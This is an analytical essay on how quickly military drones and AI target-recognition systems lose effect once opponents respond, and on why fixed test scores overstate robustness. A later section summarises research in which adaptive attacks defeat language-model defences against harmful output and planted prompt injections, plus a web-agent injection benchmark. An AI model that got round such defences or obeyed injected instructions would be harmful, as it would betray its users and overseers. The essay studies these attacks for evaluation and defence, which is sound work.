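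Testing a remedy on real trucks is slow. Suppose drones normally hit 30 percent of the trucks on the road. If three striped trucks get through, that is weak evidence that the stripes work, because three plain trucks would all get through 34 percent of the time (0.7³). Ten plain trucks would all get through only 3 percent of the time, so ten striped trucks getting through is much stronger evidence, although fog during their trips could also explain the result.

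An army that finds a working countermeasure then has to distribute it. Bronk and Watling expected software to speed up the analysis of radio signals, so the main remaining delays would be checking that the countermeasure works and sending the data files to every jammer. Jamming also disrupts the army that uses it. Both sides in Ukraine lose a significant share of their small drones to their own electronic warfare, so commanders can't leave every jammer on. Paint doesn't interfere with an army's own drones, but someone has to apply it to each truck.

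Meanwhile, the drone unit has to notice that its hit rate has fallen. Suppose it launches 20 drones a week, and 70 percent normally hit. Through bad luck alone, it would get ten hits or fewer in about one week in 20. If the true rate drops to 50 percent, that will happen in about 59 percent of weeks. The unit may therefore need several weeks to be sure, and a unit that launches only five drones a week needs longer. Pooling results from several units reveals the drop sooner.

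Ukraine pools results in this way after large Russian air raids. In Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov describes reviews in which analysts trace the path of each missile and drone and work out why some got through. Commanders use the findings to change where they place mobile fire groups, electronic warfare systems and interceptor drones. A strike drone is harder to review because it destroys itself, and its video may stop before the failure. A scout drone can film the miss, but its footage can't show what score the strike drone's onboard model gave the target.

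To retrain the model, developers need pictures of the new countermeasure. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms collect them from their own battlefield operations and from social media. Military authorities can also select relevant footage from the defence ministry's much larger collection and let firms train on it in a protected environment. The firms favour small models trained on small datasets because they run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. Even so, developers have only a few pictures to work with when a countermeasure such as a striped truck first appears.

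Checking the new version can take longer than training it. Patt told Congress that approving American military software for use often takes months and sometimes years. RUSI's *Unshackling Training with Drones in the Army* reports that British regulators had not yet cleared any small armed drone to operate over land, although manufacturers update such drones every few months or even weeks. An army at war can accept more risk than these rules allow. But a hastily retrained detector may also start flagging civilian trucks, an error that only a check would reveal.

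Finally, the new version has to reach the drones. Patt said that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50 percent "efficiency" with their drones, while units that relied on companies for changes struggled to reach 20 percent. The first group may also have had better pilots or an easier sector, so the programmers may not explain the whole gap. Bronk and Watling also recommend placing software developers inside drone units.

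### Where the usual figures come from

The claim that a new weapon works at its best for two weeks comes from interviews in Ukraine. Bronk and Watling wrote that, as of mid-2023, a newly deployed navigation or control system for drones stayed at peak effectiveness for about two weeks on average, then degraded over the next four. They cite visits to Ukrainian drone training centres, interviews with operators and technical specialists in July 2023, and interviews with the General Staff in August 2022. The figure is an estimate by people with direct experience, not a measurement. Bronk and Watling don't say how many systems the average covers, or how far performance had to fall before they considered the peak over.

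Patt's written testimony applied the two-week figure for drone navigation and control to any "new weapon system". Online.ua then reported that a weapon reaches its peak about two weeks before countermeasures appear, which is a different claim because that peak could come after a year in service.

The claim that a radio lasts three months also comes from Patt's written testimony. Patt gave a shorter figure aloud, three weeks. That is probably not a transcription error, because Defense One's *Today's battles happen at the pace of software* (2024) quotes it too. Patt gave no data for either figure. A footnote in the written testimony credits Jack Watling, the co-author of *Mass Precision Strike*, but doesn't name a document.

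Patt's three written figures closely match the timetable in *Mass Precision Strike*. Patt gave two weeks for weapons in general, six weeks for Excalibur and three months for radios. In the timetable, the peak lasts two weeks, the decline ends at six weeks, and jamming works across the front by twelve weeks. The match may be a coincidence. But if all three figures came from the same estimates about drones, they don't confirm one another, and the six-week figure may not describe Excalibur.

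### Calculating a half-life

A half-life makes such claims comparable. It is the time in which a system's success rate falls by half after opponents begin to respond. If the rate falls by the same proportion every week, then

p(t) = p₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where p₀ is the success rate at the start, t is the time since then, and h is the half-life. Rearranging gives h = t / log₂(p₀/p). In Patt's written figures for Excalibur, the rate falls from 70 to 6 percent, which is a factor of 11.7, or 3.5 halvings. Dividing six weeks by 3.5 gives a half-life of 1.7 weeks.

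| Figures for Excalibur | Fall | Time assumed | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% to 6% | 6 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| Patt, aloud, taking "a few months" as three | 70% to 6% | 13 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Online.ua, mid-January to mid-August | 55% to 6% | 30 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
| Online.ua, start of January to end of August | 55% to 6% | 35 weeks | 10.9 weeks |

The longest half-life is more than six times the shortest, although all four rows describe the same shell and end at the same 6 percent. After ten weeks, a weapon that started with a 70 percent hit rate would hit about 1 percent of the time if its half-life were 1.7 weeks, but 37 percent of the time if its half-life were 11 weeks. A commander would have given up on the first weapon but would probably still be firing the second. Excalibur has better records than almost any other weapon in the war, so a single quoted figure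 for a less studied weapon could easily be wrong by a similar factor.

Even the Ukrainian figures don't fully agree. Online.ua also reports that the cost of a successful hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, a factor of 6.3. If the price of a shell stayed the same, the hit rate should have fallen by the same factor, but it fell by a factor of 9.2. Over the 30 weeks, the cost figures give a half-life of about 11 weeks, rather than the 9 weeks given by the hit rate.

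The formula also assumes a steady decline, which the monthly figures don't show. The rate fell from 55 to 7 percent between January and July, a half-life of about 9 weeks, but only from 7 to 6 percent between July and August, a half-life of about 20 weeks. Bronk and Watling describe two weeks of peak performance followed by a decline, which would not fit the formula either, and they give no success rates from which to calculate a half-life.

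A half-life can also depend heavily on which success rate is used. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81% in December"* reports that Ukraine intercepted 98 percent of Russia's long-range drones in February 2025 and 80 percent in October. The share of drones that got through therefore rose from 2 to 20 percent, doubling about every ten weeks. Over the same period, the interception rate had a half-life of more than two years, which makes the defence look stable.

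### What a faster repair is worth

Suppose a system works for *L* days before an effective countermeasure appears, and its owner then needs a repair time of *R* days to field a working fix. If each fix restores the full effect and the opponent takes another *L* days to defeat it, the system is effective for L/(L+R) of the time.

A system that works for 14 days and then takes 42 days to repair is effective for 14 of every 56 days, or 25 percent of the time. Cutting the repair time to 14 days doubles this to 50 percent. Making the system harder to defeat, so that it lasts 28 days but still takes 42 days to repair, raises it only to 40 percent. In this example, cutting the repair time to a third helps more than doubling how long the system lasts.

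Faster repair helps less if the countermeasure is only partly effective. Suppose 70 percent of attacks succeed while a version works, and 20 percent succeed while the owner repairs it. The average success rate is 32.5 percent with a 42-day repair and 45 percent with a 14-day repair. The faster repair doubles the share of time that the version works, but increases successful attacks by only 38 percent.

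An owner can also start on the next version before the current one fails. Three teams that each need 42 days, and start 14 days apart, could deliver a new version every 14 days. This suits changes that developers can plan without knowing the next countermeasure, such as a different control signal. It works less well for a detector because developers can't photograph a new paint scheme before it exists, although they could begin with artificial images of likely camouflage.

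These calculations treat *L* as fixed. An opponent who has already beaten five versions may beat the sixth faster, because the jammers are in place and the crews have practice.

### Attacks that come faster with practice

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) found a pattern of this kind in the timing of fatal attacks by insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, and by terrorist groups worldwide. If τ₁ is the interval between the first two days with fatal attacks, the interval number *n* is roughly

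τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

where *b* measures how fast the attacks speed up. With a first interval of 100 days and *b* = 0.5, the fourth interval is 50 days, the sixteenth is 25 and the hundredth is 10. If *b* is 0, the pace stays the same, and if *b* is negative, the attacks become rarer. The researchers estimated τ₁ and *b* separately for each province. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the intervals should then lie close to a straight line with slope −*b*.

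They explain the pattern as a race between the insurgents (the "Red Queen") and the army (the "Blue King"). In the simplest version, each round moves the insurgents' lead up or down at random, so the lead's typical size grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals between them shrink by a factor of the square root of *n*, so *b* is 0.5. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* compares the result to the learning curves of people who build aeroplanes or perform complicated surgery. Johnson's (2011) review article, *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, sets the pattern in a wider context that includes criminal gangs and illicit activity online.

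In *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a reply on the research blog The Monkey Cage, a political scientist objected first to the data. The Afghan data cover 440 bomb attacks that killed American soldiers, about 2 percent of the at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found. For Iraq, the share is about 1.4 percent. The model also leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting for. Johnson and colleagues dismissed at least six rival explanations after comparing graphs by eye.

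Low coverage alone wouldn't ruin the estimate if the share of bombs that killed someone had stayed constant, but armies in both countries were trying to reduce that share with armour and jammers. Suppose insurgents lay ten bombs a month and one in ten kills a soldier, so there is one fatal attack a month. Later they lay 40 a month, and better armour lowers the share to one in 20. Fatal attacks double to two a month, and the model would show the insurgents gaining an advantage, even though each bomb is half as likely to kill a soldier.

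The same problem would arise with drones. Russia could hit trucks more often by launching more drones, even if each drone became less effective. Testing whether *L* shrinks with practice would require the dates of many successive countermeasures against one weapon. The public record for the JDAM bomb kit has two or three such dates, too few to fit a curve.

### Weapons that kept or regained their effect

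Some weapons have lost their effect quickly without any jamming. European Security & Defence's *The Search for Game-Changers in Ukraine* (2022) describes a rapid drop in reported strikes by Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone, in the fifth week of the 2022 invasion. The article concludes that Russian air defences and aircraft had most likely shot down most of the TB2s, and that Ukraine then used the rest more cautiously. The number of reported strikes depends on how many drones were left and how much footage Ukraine chose to publish, as well as on the weapon's success rate, so it can't be used to calculate a half-life for the drone's effect.

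Other weapons have stayed effective much longer. Russia's UMPK kit turns an ordinary bomb into a glide bomb with cheap satellite guidance. Russia was using it in 2023, and in February 2025 Watling and Reynolds wrote that Ukraine still had no effective countermeasure. Russia planned to build 70,000 kits that year, up from 40,000. Watling and Reynolds give no hit rate, so jamming may have made the bombs less accurate. But aircraft release them from 30 to 90 km away, out of reach of most air defences, and a bomb of 500 kg or more can miss a trench by some distance and still bury the people in it. Excalibur also used satellite guidance, but a 155 mm shell has to land much closer to its target.

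Fibre-optic drones, which jammers can't affect, have also remained effective. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) dates their impact to mid-2024. A year later, Ukraine was putting nets over major roads, and the drones had become more dangerous. Their reach grew from around 7 km in early spring 2025 to around 20 km in the summer, and they could follow trucks into forests, where trees had previously blocked the pilots' radio signals.

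A weapon can also stay useful at a low success rate. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in late 2024, and most of those that hit an armoured vehicle didn't destroy it. Yet small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, partly because artillery was in short supply. Without changing the drones, crews also restored some of their effect by waiting for gaps in the jamming or having artillery fire at the jammers first.

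| System | First use | First countermeasure | Measured change | Repair or later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | At the latest, the start of the 2022 invasion | Air defences and aircraft, within about five weeks | Fewer reported strikes; no success rate | Ukraine used the rest more cautiously |
| Excalibur | 2022 | Jamming; exact start unknown | 55% to 6%, January to August 2023 | Nobody showed a successful repair before deliveries ended |
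| JDAM | February 2023 | Jamming, within weeks | Hit rate at its lowest in July | Improved version in May; above 60% for much of the year |
| New drone navigation or control systems | Up to mid-2023 | Jamming or spoofing, after about two weeks at the peak | No success rate | New software and signals |
| UMPK glide bombs | By 2023 | None effective by February 2025 | No hit rate | Production increased |
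| Fibre-optic drones | Mid-2024 | Nets by July 2025 | No hit rate | Reach grew from about 7 to 20 km |
| Ukraine's defence against long-range drones | Before 2025 | Better Russian antennas and guidance, early 2025 | Interceptions fell from 98% to 80%, February to October 2025 | Russian hits per 100 drones fell by two-thirds by May 2026 |
| Hornet over supply roads | January or February 2026 | Striped paint, by the end of May | None | Unknown |

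Only the rows for Excalibur and Ukraine's air defence give both a starting rate and a later one. Excalibur is a shell without a camera and the air defence is a whole network, and neither resembles a drone with a trained model. The data on repair dates are more limited, and even for JDAM it is unclear how long the improved version worked.

### Reasons the public figures may mislead

Dramatic failures attract more attention than slow ones. Suppose armies introduce ten weapons, and two fail after three months while the other eight last a year. If journalists write only about the two, readers will conclude that new weapons last three months, although the average is more than ten. The choice of starting point can also exaggerate a fall. The 55 percent for Excalibur was the highest rate in its series, and when monthly rates vary by chance, the highest is partly luck.

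Secrecy also distorts the public evidence, though not always in the same direction. An army has good reason to hide a weapon's failure while it still uses the weapon, and to hide a repair that works. The Excalibur figures became public after Ukrainian crews had stopped firing the shell.

The people who provide the figures often have an interest in what they show. Patt was arguing for faster software approval, and the figures that show the quickest collapse support that case best. Manufacturers benefit from claims that their guidance beats jamming, and ministers benefit from good news. Ukrinform's headline says that Ukraine doubled its interception rate for Shaheds in four months, but the rate was already around 80 percent, so it couldn't have doubled. Fedorov said that the share shot down by interceptor drones had doubled, which can happen without any change in the overall rate if those drones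 replace guns and missiles.

A system's effect can also fall for several reasons at once. Watling and Reynolds say that the failure rate for FPV drones depends on the sector and the pilots' skill, and that weather and jamming can ground the drones for long periods. A unit that switches to inexperienced pilots in a foggy November will see its hit rate fall even if the Russians add no countermeasures. Unless the unit's records separate these causes, anyone who uses them to calculate a half-life will attribute the whole fall to the Russians.

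The baseline may be uncertain. Watling and Reynolds' figures imply that 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones reached their targets, while CSIS's figure for strikes without automatic guidance is only 10 to 20 percent. The two may not count the same thing, but the choice of baseline greatly affects how much terminal guidance appears to help. If it raises the rate to 70 percent, that is a sevenfold gain from 10 percent but less than a doubling from 40 percent.

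### How much of this applies to trained models

No published account of the war appears to give the success rate of the same target-recognition model at two dates, so nobody outside the armies and manufacturers can calculate how quickly a model loses accuracy. The frequent retraining that CSIS describes suggests that the models do lose accuracy, but it doesn't show whether this takes weeks or years.

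The Hornet is the closest there is to a case with known dates. About four months passed between its first combat flights over the supply roads and the first widely reported truck painted with stripes. That interval measures how long the Russians took to try a countermeasure, not how long they took to find one that worked. The actual delay could have been shorter, since some crews may have painted their trucks before anyone photographed them, or longer, since Russian units nearer the front had faced the basic Hornet since 2025. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, a podcast episode on the fighting in spring 2026, mentions the Hornet among the drones Ukraine used to regain its advantage, so the paint had evidently not yet solved the problem.

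Neither Excalibur's half-life nor the two-week figure in *Mass Precision Strike* shows how quickly countermeasures reduce the effect of machine targeting. The two-week figure depends on an opponent recording radio signals. Patt's comparison of units with and without programmers suggests that quick local changes help, but he didn't say whether the programmers were changing target recognition, radio settings or flight controls.

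A useful record would show, week by week, how often one version of a model detected the same kind of target under similar conditions, including the trucks it missed. It would also separate recognition failures from lost communication links and lost target locks. Ukrainian units could assemble much of this from their video archives by comparing the targets scouts saw with those the strike drones flagged. They have little reason to publish the result while the war continues, because Russian crews could learn from it which paint works.

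## Why scores on fixed tests overstate robustness

Without week-by-week records from the field, outsiders usually have only a targeting model's score on a fixed test set, whose cases do not change in response to the model. Even an accurate score can reveal little about how the model will perform once truck crews respond to it, because the test measures different kinds of error from those that occur on the battlefield.

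### Three kinds of error

Let *f* be a detector, *x* an image, and *y* the correct answer for that image. The loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) is 1 if the detector gets the image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average error is

A = mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over images x from D

where *D* is the mix of scenes that supplied the training images. Testers estimate *A* by keeping some images out of training and counting the detector's mistakes on them.

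For the second quantity, the testers write down a set *S* of changes, such as snow, dusk and a camouflage net. "No change" also belongs to the set. The worst error over the stated changes is

W = mean over images x from D of the largest ℓ(f(s(x)), y) for any change s in S

An image therefore counts as a mistake if any change in the set makes the detector fail on it.

The third quantity is the error after a reply. An opponent watches the detector at work, or only sees which trucks survive, and then decides what to do. The decision affects how the trucks look and also where and when they appear, so it replaces *D* with a new mix, *D*′:

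R = mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over images x from D′, where D′ depends on f

Nobody can collect test images from *D*′ in advance, because it doesn't exist until the opponent has met the detector.

A low *A* does not guarantee a low *R*, even if every image is familiar. Suppose 95 percent of the trucks in *D* stand in the open, where the detector misses 1 percent of them, and 5 percent stand in deep shade, where it misses 81 percent. The average error is 5 percent (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81). If the crews notice that trucks in the shade survive and park all of them there, *R* is 81 percent, even though no truck has new paint and the test set included shade.

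If the opponent can't make any kind of scene more than *k* times as common as it is in *D*, then *R* is at most *k* × *A*, because each mistake counts at most *k* times as heavily. If the crews can only double the share of trucks in the shade, the limit is 10 percent and the actual error is 9 percent. Moving every truck into the shade makes such scenes 20 times as common, which raises the limit to 100 percent, and no error rate can exceed that anyway.

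Another reason *W* fails is that it doesn't cover changes outside *S*. Suppose two detectors give identical outputs on every image in *D* and on every changed version that *S* can produce. They have the same *A* and the same *W*, so testers can't tell them apart by measuring either score. But on trucks painted with swirls, which are not in *S*, the first detector is always right and the second is always wrong. Crews who face the second detector paint swirls on their trucks, and *R* rises to 100 percent.

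*R* could not exceed *W* if *S* contained everything the opponent could do to a truck's appearance and the mix of scenes stayed the same. Even then, testers would have to find the worst change for each image. A computer can try every change if there are three, but if there are billions, it can try only some of them and may miss one that causes a mistake. The *W* that testers measure is therefore often too low.

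### A new sensor, and snow

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 percent.

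If the program gave every object a score of 0.90, the 0.70 threshold from the invented truck example would accept them all, and three out of four would be wrong. A threshold therefore offers little protection after a change of sensor.

Simpson gave round figures and did not say how many images were involved. Nobody was trying to deceive the program, and Simpson blamed the training data, so this is a case of distribution shift. Retellings can obscure this, as when Air Force Times writes that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions". Defense One, however, describes an experiment with a second sensor.

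The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended it to satellite images. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 percent one week into its first combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about Maven, reports that its early detections were wrong more than half the time. These figures can both be true if they measure different things. Suppose 100 people and vehicles are in view, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the objects, but 100 of its 180 boxes, or about 56 percent, are wrong.

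In the summer of 2020, American soldiers fired a rocket at a decommissioned tank in North Carolina that had no crew to hide or move it. An AI program had picked the tank out of satellite images, and the soldiers had confirmed the choice. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg report, describes this as the first time American soldiers struck a target that AI had located and identified.

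The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts also comes from the Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report. Air Force Times reported that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter whose book Kraus reviewed, told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in deserts recognised almost nothing in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, she said, they could not recognise objects in the snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. The Americans gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models. Detection scores,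 which had fallen to 10 to 30 percent, then began to recover.

Snow and greenery could have been in *S* from the beginning, so a better list would have exposed these failures before the war.

Maven has spread to every American combatant command since then. The military has collected many images of Chinese ships, and a newer model can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses American efforts to put target recognition on autonomous drones, which Manson said had not succeeded. Air Force Times still quoted the 60 and 84 percent figures in spring 2026, but they describe models that the suppliers have since retrained. No newer public comparison with analysts seems to have replaced them.

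### Eight Marines

In the Air Force and Maven cases, conditions changed, but nobody changed them to defeat the software. A test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, comes closer to measuring *R*. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account.

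The detector belonged to DARPA's Squad X programme and was meant to warn an infantry squad of approaching people. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, according to Business Insider, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and one walked behind branches from a fir tree.

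The sample is small, but luck doesn't explain the result. All eight Marines got through, in at most seven separate approaches because two of them shared a box. If the detector had caught half of such approaches, all seven would have succeeded only once in 128 tries (0.5⁷).

The story rests on what Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre. Root doesn't seem to have said when the test took place, but DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field experiments in 2018 and early 2019, so the detector probably dates from around then. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. A current detector would probably recognise a somersaulting person, because its training images are much more varied. The box is harder to deal with because it hides the person completely,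 so the software would have to treat a moving box as suspicious.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave Air Force Times a more recent estimate from a war in which opponents do respond. He said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's impression and isn't based on a count, but it estimates *R* rather than *A*.

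### Attacks designed for a particular defence

For more than a decade, some machine-learning researchers have looked for small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, while others have proposed defences. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) adds that the attackers design their attack only after the defenders have completely specified the defence, and that they can respond if the defenders then modify it.

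Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Some defences only made the gradient useless, for example by adding random steps. These defences looked strong because standard attacks failed, but the images that could fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Using attacks that worked around the useless gradients, they defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

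They also recommended choosing the best attack for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and a second attack also fools it on 40, including ten of the same images. A report that lists the attacks separately shows a 40 percent error rate for each, but an opponent who can choose between them for every image can raise the error rate to 70 percent.

By 2020, many developers were testing their defences against their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated thirteen such defences. In one case, the developers' adaptive attack had done about as well as an attack by somebody unaware of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues called this a red flag, because knowing the defence should almost always help an attacker a good deal. The adaptive attack was probably poor, so its failure was weak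 evidence that the defence was robust. They considered tests with an unaware attacker interesting only as a sanity check.

When the field turned to language models, fixed tests became common again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve defences meant to stop a model from producing harmful content or obeying instructions planted in its input by an outsider. Most of the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tuned automated searches to each defence and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defences.

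Against two of these defences, one benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 percent of cases, while a search that adapted to the defence succeeded in more than 95 percent. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test procedure, so their percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

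A small lead on a fixed test may not matter much either. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector which is ten percent stronger on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. This claim may be biased, because it supports the paper's own proposal to combine unrelated signals instead of improving a single one. The paper also argues that the defences that hold up tend to use something the attacker cannot easily manipulate. The heat of a truck's running engine, for example, is harder to manipulate than its paint.

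*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) sets out a test whose rules reflect these lessons. It covers models that operate a web browser and may encounter a malicious page. The attacker refines the page separately for each defence and can use the defence's explanations as feedback. Against a defence that raises alarms, an attack succeeds only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. In another setting, the attacker cannot query the target and must reuse pages prepared against a different model.

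### Repairing a Go program

The board game Go has a longer record of attack and repair. The best programs play far better than any human, judging by games against opponents who are trying to play well. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained an opponent to find the faults of one program, KataGo. That opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

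The opponent won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, not by playing good Go. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. The attack could still win when KataGo searched for longer, examining up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

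KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports the results of training new opponents against the repaired versions.

| KataGo version | Opponent | Positions KataGo examined per move | Opponent's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repairs | Original ring attack | Superhuman settings | Over 97% |
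| December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The repairs had some effect, but the drop from 65 to 56 percent may come from deeper search rather than the added training, because KataGo examined 16 times as many positions in the last row as in the one above it. Even 56 percent is a very poor result for a program that no human can beat by ordinary play.

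Before the May 2024 version, KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack that won 65 percent of games, but the next opponent won with a ring of a different shape. Another opponent used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones. The researchers also tried several rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but newly trained opponents beat those versions too.

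The rules of Go define every legal move, so a complete *S* exists for Go but not for a battlefield. Even the complete *S* didn't help the developers, because there are far too many sequences of moves to check.

### What a fixed test leaves out

The Marines' somersaults are one action that nobody listed. Testers can add somersaults to the next version of *S*, but they can only add what they imagine, and the opponent has a reason to try something else. Some responses don't alter the image of a truck. If the opponent shoots down the scout drone, the detector never receives an image, and no collection of images can represent that.

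A fixed test also lets only the developer learn, whereas in war both sides learn from each engagement. The developer's learning can make even the average error look too low. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector, all with a true error of 5 percent, on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone makes their scores differ, and if the versions err independently, the best one will typically show an error of about 3.7 percent. The developer reports that version, although it is no better than the others.

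The score also leaves out how much it costs the opponent to defeat a detector. If a tin of paint defeats one detector and only a heated screen around the whole truck defeats another, the second detector is much more useful, even if both have the same *A*, the same *W* and, once the opponent has paid for the countermeasure, the same *R*. Nasr and colleagues also set cost aside. They assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to find out whether a defence works rather than how expensive it is to break.

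A fixed test also doesn't show how long a repair took. After the retraining in 2022, a test on snowy images would have shown the improved Maven, but not its failure to recognise tanks in the earlier weeks, when the Russian column was on the road to Kyiv. Manson made a similar point about the opening days of a war, when an army is least able to wait for a better model.

How operators use detections matters as much as the detections themselves. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Manson about the first trials in Somalia, where the software judged each video frame separately and its boxes flickered on and off. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds an object in 80 percent of frames misses it in about six frames every second. The analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests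 Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier DARPA tests in which at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant. By contrast, Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with Maven's suggestions in rapid succession.

If the figures of 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for analysts are shares of objects found, an analyst who reviews only what Maven flags, and recognises 84 percent of it, would find about 50 percent of the objects (0.60 × 0.84), far fewer than without Maven. If the analyst also searches independently and accepts Maven's correct detections, they would together find about 94 percent (1 − 0.40 × 0.16), because an object is missed only when both miss it. In practice, both will tend to miss the same well-hidden objects, so the gain would be smaller.

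A correct detection can also lead to a false engagement. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a vehicle that Maven detected, and human observers had missed, near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm worker named Barakat who said they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. A test that checks whether a model finds vehicles would count this detection as a success, because there was a vehicle.

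### What fixed tests are good for

Researchers who criticise fixed tests still use them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's language model, calls non-adaptive attacks valuable for establishing a baseline, although they often fail to account for an attacker who adapts. Anyone can repeat a fixed test and should get the same result, which is harder with human opponents because the result depends on who they are, how long they have and how rested they are.

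Fixed tests also make systems comparable. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 260 publications on recognising targets in radar images and calls for fair and comprehensive common benchmarks. It recommends judging systems by accuracy, generalisation to new conditions, robustness and efficiency. Its robustness criterion includes jamming and deliberate changes to the image, so a benchmark built on it could estimate *W* as well as *A*. Comparison is harder without a common measure. Maven's team had no figure for human performance at first, so it struggled to say whether the software was better or worse than people.

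The strongest argument for fixed tests is that a bad score is conclusive, even though a good one isn't. An opponent can always choose to do nothing, so the best reply is at least as damaging as no reply, and a competent opponent will make *R* at least as large as *A*. If a detector misses 40 percent of trucks that nobody has tried to hide, testers don't need to hire people to hide trucks from it. They can reject the model in minutes with a fixed test and hire opponents only for the models that pass.

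Large fixed tests also give more precise estimates than small trials with people. With 1,000 independent images and an error rate of 5 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. The result that eight Marines went undetected is much less certain. Even if their attempts had been independent, a detector that catches 31 percent of such approaches would still miss all eight in about one of every 20 such trials. A large set of civilian images can show whether retraining has raised the rate of false prompts for civilian trucks from 1 to 3 percent, which a short trial with Marines cannot do.

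A poor adaptive test can be more misleading than a fixed one, because it is presented as evidence about an opponent who responds and a fixed test is not. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had all passed some kind of adaptive test, which gave them more credibility than a fixed score alone would have.

Successful attacks can become fixed tests. Developers could add photographs of people under boxes to the next test set, to detect whether a later change had accidentally undone the repair. KataGo's developers similarly used earlier attacks for training. But passing such a test shows only that the old attack no longer works. The next opponent can try a variation, such as a ring of stones with a different shape.

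### Where the laboratory comparison breaks down

Laboratory attackers can usually make far more attempts than a truck crew can. One well-known automated attack on language models, which Nasr and colleagues cite as an example of a resource-intensive method, sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. If a transport unit makes 50 trips a week and needs ten to judge one paint scheme, it can test five schemes a week. Testing 256,000 would take almost a thousand years. The unit could avoid this limit only by recovering a working copy of the model from a wreck.

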